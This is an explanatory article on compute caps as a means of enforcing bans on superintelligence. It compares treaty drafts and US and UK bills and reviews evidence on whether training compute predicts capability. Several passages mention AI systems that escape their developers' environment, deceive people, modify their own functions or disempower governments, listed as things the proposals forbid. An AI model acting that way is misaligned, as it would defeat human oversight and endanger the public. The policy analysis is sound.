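# Compute caps as a way to enforce a ban on superintelligence

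## Banning superintelligence by limiting training compute

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. Some people who want to ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, propose to enforce the ban with such a cap. Most of them also want the cap to fall over the years, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

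So far, compute caps of this kind exist only in essays, treaty drafts and bills, and the compute thresholds that governments have put into law are milder. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the European Union's requirements for developers whose general-purpose models pass 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A developer that does this may continue past the threshold, which a cap would prohibit.

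### What training compute measures

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters a little each time to reduce the errors. The usual unit for counting this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training process.

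That total is an amount of computation, as distinct from a chip's speed, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy some 5,300 of these chips for a week, and rather more in practice, since chips in real training runs fall short of their rated speed. Heim and Koessler also estimate that renting the hardware costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, which implies around $700,000 for 10^24. These figures exclude salaries and the experiments that precede the main run.

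Developers call the main training run pre-training. Post-training is any further training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning typically takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training. Yet they cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The 1% figure predates the large reinforcement-learning runs of later years, but the mismatch between how much compute a step uses and how much it improves the model is still a problem for regulators who rely on compute limits.

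Inference is the computation that a finished model uses each time it runs. A limit on training compute does not touch it.

Lowering the cap over time offsets algorithmic progress. If a training method becomes three times more efficient, a run of 10^24 FLOP does what previously took 3 × 10^24, so a cap that stays at 10^24 has in effect tripled. To hold capability constant, officials would have to cut the cap to a third, about 3.3 × 10^23, and after a second threefold gain, to about 1.1 × 10^23. In general, if efficiency has improved by a factor E since a cap C took effect, a cap of C/E permits the same capability as before.

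Numbers fixed in law do become outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold within months. The threshold dates from 2023, and the European Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had asked for an update. When a reporting threshold is outdated, the wrong developers have to file reports. An outdated cap is more serious, because models can become more capable every year without anyone breaking the law.

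### Why a ban on an outcome needs a number

Suppose a law bans superintelligence but sets no other limits. An inspector who visits a company before a large training run could not check whether the model will comply. The law forbids a level of performance, which cannot be tested until the model exists.

A superintelligent system can be tested only once it exists, which may be too late. Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME, that people who get the safety of such a system wrong on the first try will not live to learn from the mistake. Even if he is wrong, a law against creating superintelligence has already failed if officials discover the breach by examining the finished system.

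Officials could try to forecast a model's performance from smaller models. Loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, is fairly predictable because it follows observed relationships with training compute, known as scaling laws. Capabilities are harder to predict. Heim and Koessler note that capabilities can jump while loss falls gradually, or appear to jump depending on how finely testers measure them. An inspector who extrapolated from last year's model might therefore miss an important jump in capability.

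Computation is much easier to know in advance. Developers choose the model's size and the quantity of data before a run starts, and a common rule of thumb for language models estimates the computation by multiplying the two together and then by six. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, that gives 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or about 10^24 FLOP. Developers need some such estimate anyway to reserve the chips. The EU AI Act relies on this, stating in a recital that training takes considerable planning, including an upfront allocation of compute, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

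Heim and Koessler add two more practical advantages. If its methods stay the same, a developer cannot use less compute without getting a weaker model, whereas it might change a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing the model's real abilities much. The company that rents out the chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion that large amounts of computation also need large amounts of conspicuous hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. The biggest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. Miotti does not expect this to last. He warns that better algorithms and more efficient chips could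 shrink the resources that superintelligence requires until monitoring becomes impossible, possibly within a few years.

The design therefore combines a ban, which states the purpose, with a cap, which gives officials something to measure while they can still stop a training run. With only a cap, a company that found an efficient enough training method could legally build a superintelligent system under the limit.

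Researchers disagree about whether compute is a good enough measure of risk to base a ban on. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They want evaluations of the model itself to determine what its developer must do, and they would allow precautionary measures based on compute only if regulators could later drop the ones that proved unnecessary. A cap rules out that second stage, because nobody can evaluate a model that nobody may train, and it blocks harmless models above the limit along with dangerous ones. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the stakes would consider this a minor drawback, but someone who thinks a first failure would probably be survivable has much less reason to accept it.

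### From a magazine essay to a treaty draft

Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay is also an early source for the falling cap. It responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, which he thought far too short. He asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the closure of the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used for training) and the tracking of every GPU sold. He also asked for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and wrote that governments should "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He allowed no exception for governments or militaries, and wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

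Yudkowsky described the ceiling on training compute in one sentence of the essay, without giving a figure, a schedule or a method of counting. But the sentence does contain the whole mechanism, which is to limit compute and then keep lowering the limit so that better training methods do not undo it.

By November 2023, Miotti (2023) had published a draft treaty, prepared with Akash Wasil, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Under Article II, states would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", which starts at 10^24 FLOP. That wording would make it illegal to keep a model above the threshold even if it was trained before the treaty. Developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards. A separate paragraph of the same article prohibits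 human-level AI, artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence without referring to compute.

The two prohibitions are separate, so a developer could violate one without violating the other. A human-level system trained with 10^23 FLOP would be banned even though it is under the compute cap. A mediocre system trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed the cap, but its capabilities would be far below those the ban covers.

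In his summary of the draft, Miotti writes that the thresholds will need to come down over time. Article III requires states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. States also recognise that both thresholds are "imperfect proxies" and that dangerous systems will need less compute as algorithms improve. But the article sets no rate of decrease and doesn't require states to lower either threshold, so if the meeting ended in deadlock, the Moratorium Threshold would presumably stay where it was. Article VI leaves adjusting the thresholds to an international agency that the parties would still have to negotiate. The agency could lift the Moratorium Threshold given compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The draft has no such clause for lifting the ban itself. Read literally, it would keep the ban in place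 after the cap was lifted, although the preamble anticipates a time when the world might be ready to create such systems.

The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, does not mention compute, chips, inspectors or penalties. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025, with signatories as far apart as Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the organisers, quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the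 statement, as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

Definitions of superintelligence vary, even within one campaign. The statement's own page defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the release Hardin wrote for the same campaign requires only that it outperform all humans at "most" of them. Miotti's treaty draft defines it as AI that exceeds human-level performance in "most or all domains". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the US senator Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar, sets a still lower threshold and includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A company and a regulator could argue for years over which of these definitions a given system meets. They would have less to argue about with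 a figure such as 10^25 operations, which defines an advanced system in the House version of that bill, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### What a working design has to settle

A compute cap has to be low enough to prevent anyone from training a superintelligence. But if it is too low, it also outlaws models that people already use and that have done no great harm, which makes the law hard to pass and harder to keep in force.

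Someone also has to decide how to lower the cap. A legislature could write a schedule into the law, or leave the decision to an official or, as Miotti proposed, to a yearly conference. The formula C/E works only if officials can measure E, and the companies that improve the algorithms have little reason to publish what they find.

Training compute is harder to define than it sounds, starting with the unit. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, while the A100 figure above refers to 16-bit operations, which are less precise and which chips perform faster. Read literally, Miotti's definition would count a training run done entirely in 16-bit arithmetic as zero. There is also disagreement about which stages of training to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that developers fine-tune the same model again and again and nobody could keep re-measuring it. Recital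 111 of the EU AI Act instead includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If a model learns from another model's answers, it is also unclear whether its total should include the other model's training compute.

A compute cap also requires someone to check compliance. Under Miotti's draft, states would report their own large concentrations of advanced chips and negotiate later about letting in independent evaluators.

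If a company stays under the cap at every stage, passes every inspection, and still produces a superintelligent system, then under the treaty draft its government has failed to prevent something it promised to prohibit. The draft binds states, however, and leaves open whether the company could use its compliance with the cap as a defense in a domestic prosecution.

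## How five proposals connect the ban to compute

Miotti's 2023 treaty draft included both a ban on superintelligence and a compute cap. Five later proposals also combine a ban with some control over compute, but the controls serve different purposes. A treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prohibits training any new model above a fixed amount of compute, whatever the model can do. A bill in the US Congress uses a compute threshold to decide which developers must stop work until a new regulator is ready. A draft British bill sets no compute threshold but would require data-centre operators to tell the government who is using their chips.

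### The outcomes they forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* at MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The draft agreement describes ASI as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". That is a high bar, since a system that outclassed every scientist and every general but did badly at one ordinary mental task would not meet it. The agreement is meant to take effect well before AI reaches that level. Its drafters want to halt progress before anyone builds human-level AI that could automate AI research, because such a system might produce a far more capable successor within months or a few years.

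*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti and others at ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It also prohibits some steps that could lead there, such as developing AI systems that can break out of the environment their developers run them in, or that improve other AI systems. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, draws the line earlier in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). He opposes building both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

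The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, makes a system illegal if it meets either of two definitions. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' press release, states one as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The other is AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

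The early summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that match or exceed human performance, as well as any system that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording could plausibly have covered models already on sale. The bill they introduced in late September 2026 requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains, so an AI that was only as good as a competent professional in many fields would no longer meet the definition.

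ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the British draft, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare the system with human intelligence. A system that was extraordinarily good at hacking but little else could conceivably qualify if it could disable enough of the state, although it would not be superintelligent in MIRI's sense. A system that outperformed people in most fields without being able to threaten the state would count as superintelligent under the American bill but not under the British draft.

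Definitions based on power avoid the argument over how many human abilities a system has to exceed, but there is no safe way to test directly whether a system could overthrow a government.

Both bills also list abilities that would suggest a system is close to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the American bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. The British draft lists "precursor skills", which are the abilities to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Under that draft, work designed to materially improve any of these skills counts as facilitating superintelligence.

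None of these rules depends on how much compute a developer used, so they would also apply to small models. Their reach is still uncertain. A ban on AI that can deceive people, for example, would cover most chatbots if officials and courts interpreted "deceive" broadly.

### Treaties and plans that rely on a cap

Under the MIRI draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and would have to accept monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was superintelligent or likely to become so.

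Some developers had already exceeded the limit by the time the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using the existing ones, which Miotti's 2023 draft would not have allowed.

Because the agreement would allow existing models but cap new ones, the most capable models in the world on the day it took effect would be ones that nobody was allowed to reproduce. New models would be worse than old ones until someone could match their capability with 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI authors expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained at the limit then would be more capable, possibly much more, than one trained at the limit in 2025.

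For this reason, the MIRI draft combines the cap with restrictions on research into better algorithms. The coalition would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues believed the whole package would be technically sufficient to forestall ASI if governments adopted it in 2025. They warned that later advances in capabilities or methods could make it less effective, and acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

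Aguirre also wants hard limits on compute, but much higher ones. He proposes a maximum of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. His training limit is a thousand times MIRI's. A run that reached it would cost about $700 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental prices.

The limit on inference restricts how much computation a finished model can use per second. A rate of 10^20 FLOP per second is roughly what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can deliver at their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. Training on the same chips at that speed would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days.

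The two training limits differ partly because Aguirre and Scher and colleagues want to allow different amounts of AI. Aguirre hopes developers can keep building powerful AI tools that stay under human control, and a low cap would rule out many of them. Scher and colleagues consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low, because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities. They accept that their agreement would forgo some beneficial AI. Someone who thought catastrophe much less likely than they do would have little reason to accept the same safety margin.

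*A Narrow Path* uses compute thresholds in a licensing system. Its authors consider general intelligence too difficult to measure directly, so they use training compute as a stand-in. They want governments to restrict it through national licences and graduated international thresholds. The plan separately prohibits particular abilities, so a developer that obeyed every threshold would still violate the plan by building a system designed to escape its environment.

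### A temporary pause in the American bill

The American bill uses compute to decide which developers have to pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which applies the pause to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. According to The Standard, the House bill counts both integer and floating-point operations, and the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. If the law counted only floating-point operations, a developer could keep part of the training out of the total by doing it in integer arithmetic.

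The pause would start immediately. While it lasted, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one that had been trained but not yet released. A chatbot already on the market could presumably stay there, but its developer could not update the underlying model.

According to Bertuzzi, tens of models were about to pass the EU's identical threshold in April 2026, so the American pause would probably affect much of the industry's newest work. But Casar has stressed that the bill leaves many AI systems unaffected. A company could still train a new model with 5 × 10^24 operations, five times what the MIRI draft allows.

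The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. As reported, that condition does not require anyone to show that advanced AI has become safe. The president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts vacant, or shorten it by filling them quickly and having the department adopt lenient rules.

After the pause, the 10^25 threshold would no longer be a cap, and a company could train a model with 10^26 operations if the department allowed it. Stan reports that a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, it would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system publicly. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, calls the 10^25 figure a "hard computational ceiling", but that is accurate only during the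 pause.

The permanent ban, by contrast, applies regardless of how much compute a developer used, as in Miotti's draft. A harmless model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the pause but could become legal once the department approved it. In the long term, the bill therefore relies on the department to prevent superintelligence by judging individual systems. To do this, the department can require plans, inspect models and, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet.

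According to the sponsors' press release, anyone who violates or circumvents either the pause or the ban would face the same penalties, up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A developer could therefore be prosecuted for an oversized training run even if the run produced nothing dangerous.

An American pause would not bind developers elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the pause would begin whether or not other countries joined. Unless China were persuaded to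 stop as well, how much the pause improved safety would depend on what American officials did with a few months' delay.

### Compute as a warning sign in the British draft

ControlAI's British draft requires the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for domestic security, to list compute as an "ASI precursor resource". The category covers measurable inputs essential to developing ASI. Listing compute would not limit how much anyone may use.

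The draft also differs from the other proposals in defining compute as the capacity of chips and systems designed or configured mainly to speed up AI work. A thousand chips have the same capacity whether a developer runs them for a day or a year, but over a year they can perform 365 times as many operations. A government could therefore have a complete record of who had access to which chips and still not know how many operations went into training any particular model.

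The Home Secretary would designate certain suppliers of compute as regulated providers, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply. Each provider would have to keep a register of its customers, recording how much compute each received and, as far as the provider knew, what it was for. Officials could ask to see the register at any time. Providers would also regularly report their total capacity and the share going to each large customer.

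"Large" here means more than a certain share of the provider's capacity, and the Home Secretary would set that share. The returns could therefore omit a customer with more chips than one they include. If the threshold were 10%, they would include a customer using 200 of a small provider's 1,000 chips (20%) but omit one using 2,000 of a large provider's 100,000 (2%). Officials could still find the second customer in the provider's register, but they would have to think of looking.

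Every provider, regulated or not, would also have to report if it knew or suspected that a customer was using its compute in connection with an offence under the Act. British banks already have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering. The Home Secretary would publish guidance on what should make a provider suspicious. That guidance might well include compute figures, but the draft itself contains none.

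Officials worried about a company could inspect its premises and test its systems. If the Home Secretary reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law or likely to break it, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to ASI, they could issue a suspension notice ordering it to stop using particular equipment or compute. The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction if a system's precursor skills approached a dangerous level, even if the developer had obeyed every rule. This direction could restrict the developer's compute for renewable periods of up to six months. The draft therefore allows limits on compute, but an official would have to impose them on one company at a time.

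Under this draft, intentionally or recklessly engaging in activities that could develop ASI is an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A very large training run is not in itself an offence. A provider that failed to keep its register would face only a civil penalty, although deliberately falsifying the information could mean up to two years in prison. These lighter penalties reflect the draft's use of compute mainly to help officials find people who may be committing the ASI offence.

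Without a compute threshold in the law, Parliament would not have to keep revising one as algorithms improved, and a large but harmless model would remain legal. But a company could start a training run of 10^27 operations without asking anyone, and officials would have to recognise the danger and act before it finished. A periodic report might reach them too late.

The monitoring could also miss compute abroad. A British company that rented chips in Texas could still commit an offence if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work was done in the United Kingdom. But the duties on providers apply to those that supply or control compute in the United Kingdom, so a foreign data centre might never send the Home Secretary any information.

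ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the legislation as a first step towards an international agreement, and the draft requires the Home Secretary to seek one. That agreement should provide for monitoring and restricting precursor resources. A British government could therefore later agree to a numerical cap in a treaty, although the draft does not commit it to any figure.

### Where the two bills stand

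Neither bill has become law. Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later, and it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans controlled at the time.

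The Democrats then won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona congresswoman who helped introduce the House bill, called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda on its first day in control. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, but Sanders intends to reintroduce his when the new one convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The sponsors could then change the bill's definitions or compute figure.

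A Democratic majority makes hearings and votes easier to get, but President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, while the Sanders–Casar bill would require government approval before release.

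Some people may support only part of the bill. Landes notes that Ansari made three separate demands, and Congress could create a regulator without passing the ban. Landes also warns against treating the success of local ballot measures as a mandate. About 33 measures restricting data centres passed, but voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and the strain on infrastructure. Even some AI safety campaigners are cautious about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

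The British bill has worse prospects. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which comes from an individual member of Parliament rather than the government. Such bills very rarely become law, because Parliament has little time to consider them. On 8 September, the day Sobel was due to present the bill, Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the government would not support it. Ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks.

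### The five designs compared

These proposals would have very different effects on a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations that produced a capable but harmless model. The run would use 20 times the compute that MIRI allows, but only 2% of what Aguirre allows. Under the American bill, it would be illegal during the pause and would need the department's permission afterwards. The British draft would let it proceed unless officials found a reason to intervene, and *A Narrow Path* would leave the decision to the licensing authority.

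| Proposal | Outcome it forbids | What compute does | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | Superintelligence, for 20 years, along with some abilities that could lead to it | Stands in for general intelligence in a licensing system | Graduated thresholds |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence; superintelligence | Sets hard limits on training and on running models | 10^27 FLOP for training; 10^20 FLOP per second for inference |
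| Scher and colleagues | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Determines which new training runs are illegal or need approval | Prohibition above 10^24 FLOP; approval and monitoring from 10^22 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | AI that exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Determines who must pause until a regulator is ready | 10^25 operations |
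| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK draft) | AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the state | Helps officials find dangerous projects | None |

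## How well training compute predicts capability

Four of the five proposals attach legal consequences to an amount of training compute. This helps to prevent superintelligence only if compute predicts reasonably well what a model can do. It predicts capability well among models that one company trains by the same method at about the same time, but much less well across different companies, methods and years.

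### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. Researchers sometimes report perplexity instead, which is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

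Researchers who train models of many sizes find that loss falls as a power of compute:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, L₀ is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer added, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Because b is small, reducing the loss takes large increases in compute. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the part of the loss above L₀ by about 11%, and halving that part would take about a million times the compute.

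A developer can fit this curve to small training runs and forecast the loss of a large one before starting it. But the curve's constants are specific to a training method and dataset, so it predicts only the results of scaling up that method with the same kind of data. A rival with a better architecture or cleaner data would have a different curve.

The formula also doesn't predict specific abilities, such as writing working software or planning a cyberattack. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data to see whether the loss of small models predicts how larger ones score on particular tasks. The scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the experimental setup could change the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how, as models grow, their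 performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on still others.

Part of the trouble may be that loss is an average, so a model could lower it by getting better at predicting common words while learning little about the rare ones that matter in a chemistry problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* therefore proposes a neural network that forecasts task scores from the losses on individual tokens. The network outperformed a standard formula by 44% across 66 tasks. Officials could use this method only if developers gave them detailed training records, whereas a compute cap requires only one number.

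*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data to the same loss have comparable capabilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. But an official comparing models from two rival companies could not assume that both were trained on the same data.

### Models with similar compute

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, compares models' training compute with their test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than random guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a set of hard mathematics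 problems, the gain was about 17 points, but individual models' scores varied more around the trend.

Denain also found that recent models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4, beat older ones trained with the same compute. So although MIRI's limit matches the change at 10^24, a limit that once kept models near random guessing would not keep doing so. The data also omit many of the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

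Epoch AI reports that capability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date across models. Companies have tended to train larger models each year, so in a simple comparison, some of the apparent benefit of compute may come from newer methods.

Meta's Llama 3 family comes close to separating the effect of compute from the effect of better training methods. Meta released eight text-only versions, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024, and its methods probably changed little in that time. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used these models to estimate how much capability extra pre-training adds, then applied the estimate to GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as the trend predicted.

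Over longer periods, methods matter a great deal. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) reports that the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from 38.6% to 77.2% in two years. She also notes that Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute as a predictor of capability than they seem, because they are based on parameter counts, and training a small model can take more compute than training a large one. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while training 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^23. Some of the improvement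 in small models may have come from training them for longer, and a compute cap would count that extra training.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

When GPT-4 was still a current model, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, though it conceded that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones.

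GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Yet it probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That comparison counts only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

The explanation is post-training, which used to take only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. In 2024 developers learned to use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance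 by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the spare compute for experiments and enough suitable training data, and faced pressure from competitors to release something soon. More compute would presumably still have produced a better model, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5 had. But even a temporary reversal is a problem for a cap, because a cap set between the two models' training compute would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

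Epoch found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than about three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold each year. Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat competitors trained with less compute.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pre-training losses, which fit this account, and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from GPT-4.5, came from post-training and reasoning. The test text was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way the losses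 were measured partly explains the shape of the graph. But if the figures are roughly right, a regulator watching only pre-training would have missed most of that progress.

Nobody appears to have published more than an informal guess at the training compute of any leading closed model of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164 on an index of general capability, without compute figures for either. Epoch does estimate how much compute several large developers use, but by company rather than by model (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). One informal guess, in the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI*, is that training Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP. It assumes 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% of their rated speed, and any of those numbers could be wrong. Public evidence on how well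 compute predicts capability therefore comes mostly from 2025 and earlier.

### Four kinds of model under a cap

Training compute predicts capability imperfectly, so a cap misclassifies some models. In the table, the cap is MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and "dangerous" means capable of becoming a superintelligence or helping to build one.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Over the cap | A general-purpose model trained with 10^27 FLOP that can do AI research without human help (plausible) | A driving model trained on road video with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP (plausible) |
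| Under the cap | A model with the same research ability that a more efficient method produces with 5 × 10^23 FLOP (plausible) | Today's small language models trained with about 10^22 FLOP (real) |

The cap correctly classifies the large research model and the small language models. Scher and colleagues consider models at the 10^22 FLOP scale harmless so far, but would keep monitoring them in case better methods made them dangerous.

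The efficient research model is the failure that matters most to supporters of a ban, because a developer could lawfully train it under the cap. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would not be robust if someone succeeded with an approach other than deep learning, and such an approach would probably need far less compute. Deep learning developers can also gain capability with less training compute. They can train a small model on a stronger one's answers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, or give a finished model more time to think, which *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes as a threat to the whole idea of training thresholds.

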